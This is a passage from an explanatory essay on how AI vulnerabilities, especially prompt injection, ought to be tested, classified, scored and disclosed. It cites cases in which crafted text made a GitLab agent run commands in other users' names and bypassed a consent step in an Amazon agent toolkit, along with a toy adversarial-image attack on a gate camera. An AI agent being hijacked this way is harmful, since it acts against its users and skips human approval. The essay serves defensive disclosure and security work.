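| Access | The attacker can email the company but cannot see the agent's actions |
| Attempt budget | Ten scenarios with 20 attempts each, and whether testing stopped at the first success |
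| Oracle | Code that checks whether dummy money left the account; for a judge model, also its version, settings and measured errors |
| Baseline | The same tasks with an ordinary email in place of the attack |
| Full trace | Every message, tool call, result and verdict, including those from failed attempts |

A report on the gate camera would also need to include the lighting, the distance and the printed picture. The full trace matters most if someone later questions the result. Chouldechova and colleagues found that they could not correct many doubtful comparisons because the original researchers had not kept detailed enough records. But a trace contains a working attack, so the company may have to give it to the product's owner and publish only the other entries.

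### A flaw with a patch and a weakness without one

The old web program on the gate computer is easy to report because its flaw already has a CVE entry and a patch. The entry usually includes a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score from 0 to 10, based on how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much damage it allows. Once the owner installs the patch, the tester can close the finding.

Some flaws in AI products fit this process well. In October 2026, GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 19 CVE entries for prompt injection. In one, a user of GitLab, a platform for software developers, could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly make it run commands in other people's names. The flaw scored 7.3, and GitLab fixed it in three new releases. In another, a crafted prompt could bypass the step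 that requires a person's consent in an Amazon toolkit for agents, which Amazon also fixed with a new release.

Both faults were in the software around the model. A weakness in what the model has learned is different, because retraining can make it harder to exploit without removing it. The depot's toy model opens the gate when 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 is above zero, and the stranger needs to alter each of the van's values by just over 0.06. If retraining changes the formula to 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.6, the van still scores −0.3, but the stranger now needs to alter each value by more than 0.1.

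Sinha and colleagues call such weaknesses unpatchable and say that security teams already manage a few. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks of the internet, is insecure by design but too widely used to replace. Engineers block the known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out and add other layers of protection. At the depot, a driver's card would be one such layer.

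The CVE programme is still working out which AI flaws to accept. According to *No CVE No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, the programme's AI working group has suggested excluding prompt injections that only bypass a filter and accepting those with a conventional security consequence, such as exposing personal data. CVE Board minutes record the group's view that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

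NVIDIA likewise argues that an entry for an individual model usually has the wrong scope, because the vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load it. This fits the GitLab flaw but not the gate camera, because if dozens of depots use the same model in different products, the weakness they share is in the model. NVIDIA also publishes its own models, so it would benefit from a rule that keeps models off the list.

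### Classes of weakness and single exploits

Sinha and colleagues propose recording unpatchable weaknesses in two layers, as software security already does. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, while CVE lists individual cases in particular products. Prompt injection already has a class, CWE-1427, which includes the GitLab and Amazon entries.

For the gate, the class would be "small changes to a picture can alter the model's decision". An instance would be a particular picture that opens the gate with one version of the model, recorded with its success rate. If the picture no longer opened the gate after retraining, the company could close the instance, but the class would stay open. Keeping the class open would stop a supplier from presenting one blocked picture as a fix for the whole class, and would remind buyers to keep the other layers.

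The proposal leaves open what counts as one instance. Two reports about a web program usually describe the same flaw if one change to the code fixes both. There is no such test for two prompts that differ by a few words, and an automated attacker can produce thousands of them. The CVE list is already growing fast, with 48,171 entries for 2025 and a forecast of 70,135 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Grouping exploits by the trick they use, or by the defence that stops them, would keep the numbers manageable, although people would sometimes disagree about the groups.

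### Scoring severity

CVSS scores can change even when the flaw does not. Amazon's flaw scored 9.2 (critical) under version 4.0 of the system and 8.1 (high) under version 3.1. For AI agents, OWASP has drafted an extension called AIVSS. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × M.

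F is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as acting without approval, using powerful tools and remembering earlier sessions. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M, the mitigation factor, runs from 0.67 to 1.

Suppose a flaw in the payment agent has a CVSS score of 6.0, F is 5 and the testers have demonstrated the attack. The uplift is 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94. With M at 1, the score rises to 7.9, which moves the flaw from medium to high. With M at 0.67, the score would be 5.3, below the original CVSS score. A supplier that rates its own defences therefore has a lot of influence over the result.

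The formula also does not include a measured success rate. Two demonstrated attacks would get the same T even if one works 60 per cent of the time and the other 0.5 per cent. One of the ten ratings covers unpredictable behaviour, but it always raises the score, even if that unpredictability makes an attack less reliable. OWASP warns that the scores only rank flaws, so users should not average them or treat 9.7 as worse than 9.4.

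Reports would be more informative if they gave severity and success rate side by side. In CAISI's tests, hijacking the agent to download and run a malicious program was serious and often worked, whereas stealing a large amount of data was serious but rarely worked. A single score could hide that difference. OWASP AI Exchange adds that a low observed rate is not enough reason to dismiss an outcome that would do great harm.

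### Who should receive the report

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the supplier privately and waits before publishing, to give the supplier time to prepare a patch. Many AI suppliers do not say whether this process covers their models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI suppliers. Only 46 (17 per cent) clarified how to report AI flaws, and some of those accepted reports through a separate channel without paying a reward. Most commonly, suppliers had not updated their policies for AI. Others explicitly excluded AI flaws or had published no policy.

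One argument for separate AI reporting centres is that a single flaw can affect many suppliers at once. An attack on one model often works on others, and one open model may be built into hundreds of products. Majumdar and colleagues propose centres that tag each report and pass it to subscribers, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". They also want a standard report form and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. A separate centre could accept problems that CVE rules out, such as biased answers, and could employ people who can assess a success rate.

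However, a person who finds a fault often cannot tell at first whether it is in the model or in the software around it, so with two channels, a report may go to the wrong one or to both. Sinha and colleagues argue that extending the existing system would be easier, faster and cheaper than building another. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, notes that the existing system also has legal backing, since US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must have vulnerability disclosure policies. It adds that the existing arrangements lack precedents for many flaws specific to machine learning, but it also describes Vultron, an established protocol for coordinating one disclosure among several suppliers.

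The need for specialists is a good reason to have AI experts assess the reports, but it does little to justify making finders choose between two places to submit them. A single intake point could accept every report, give it one identifier and use tags like those of Majumdar and colleagues to send it to the right people. It could pass problems with no security consequence, such as bias, to a different body.

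Deciding when to disclose would still be difficult. Sinha and colleagues expect unpatchable weaknesses to need longer disclosure periods and more coordination, especially in open models, whose developers cannot recall copies already downloaded. But finders who wait for a complete fix may wait forever, leaving other users exposed without knowing it. Finders could instead disclose the class of weakness first and the specific instance later. The haulage company, for example, could immediately warn other depots that the camera should not control a gate on its own, but withhold the picture that opens the gate until the model's developer has had time to retrain.
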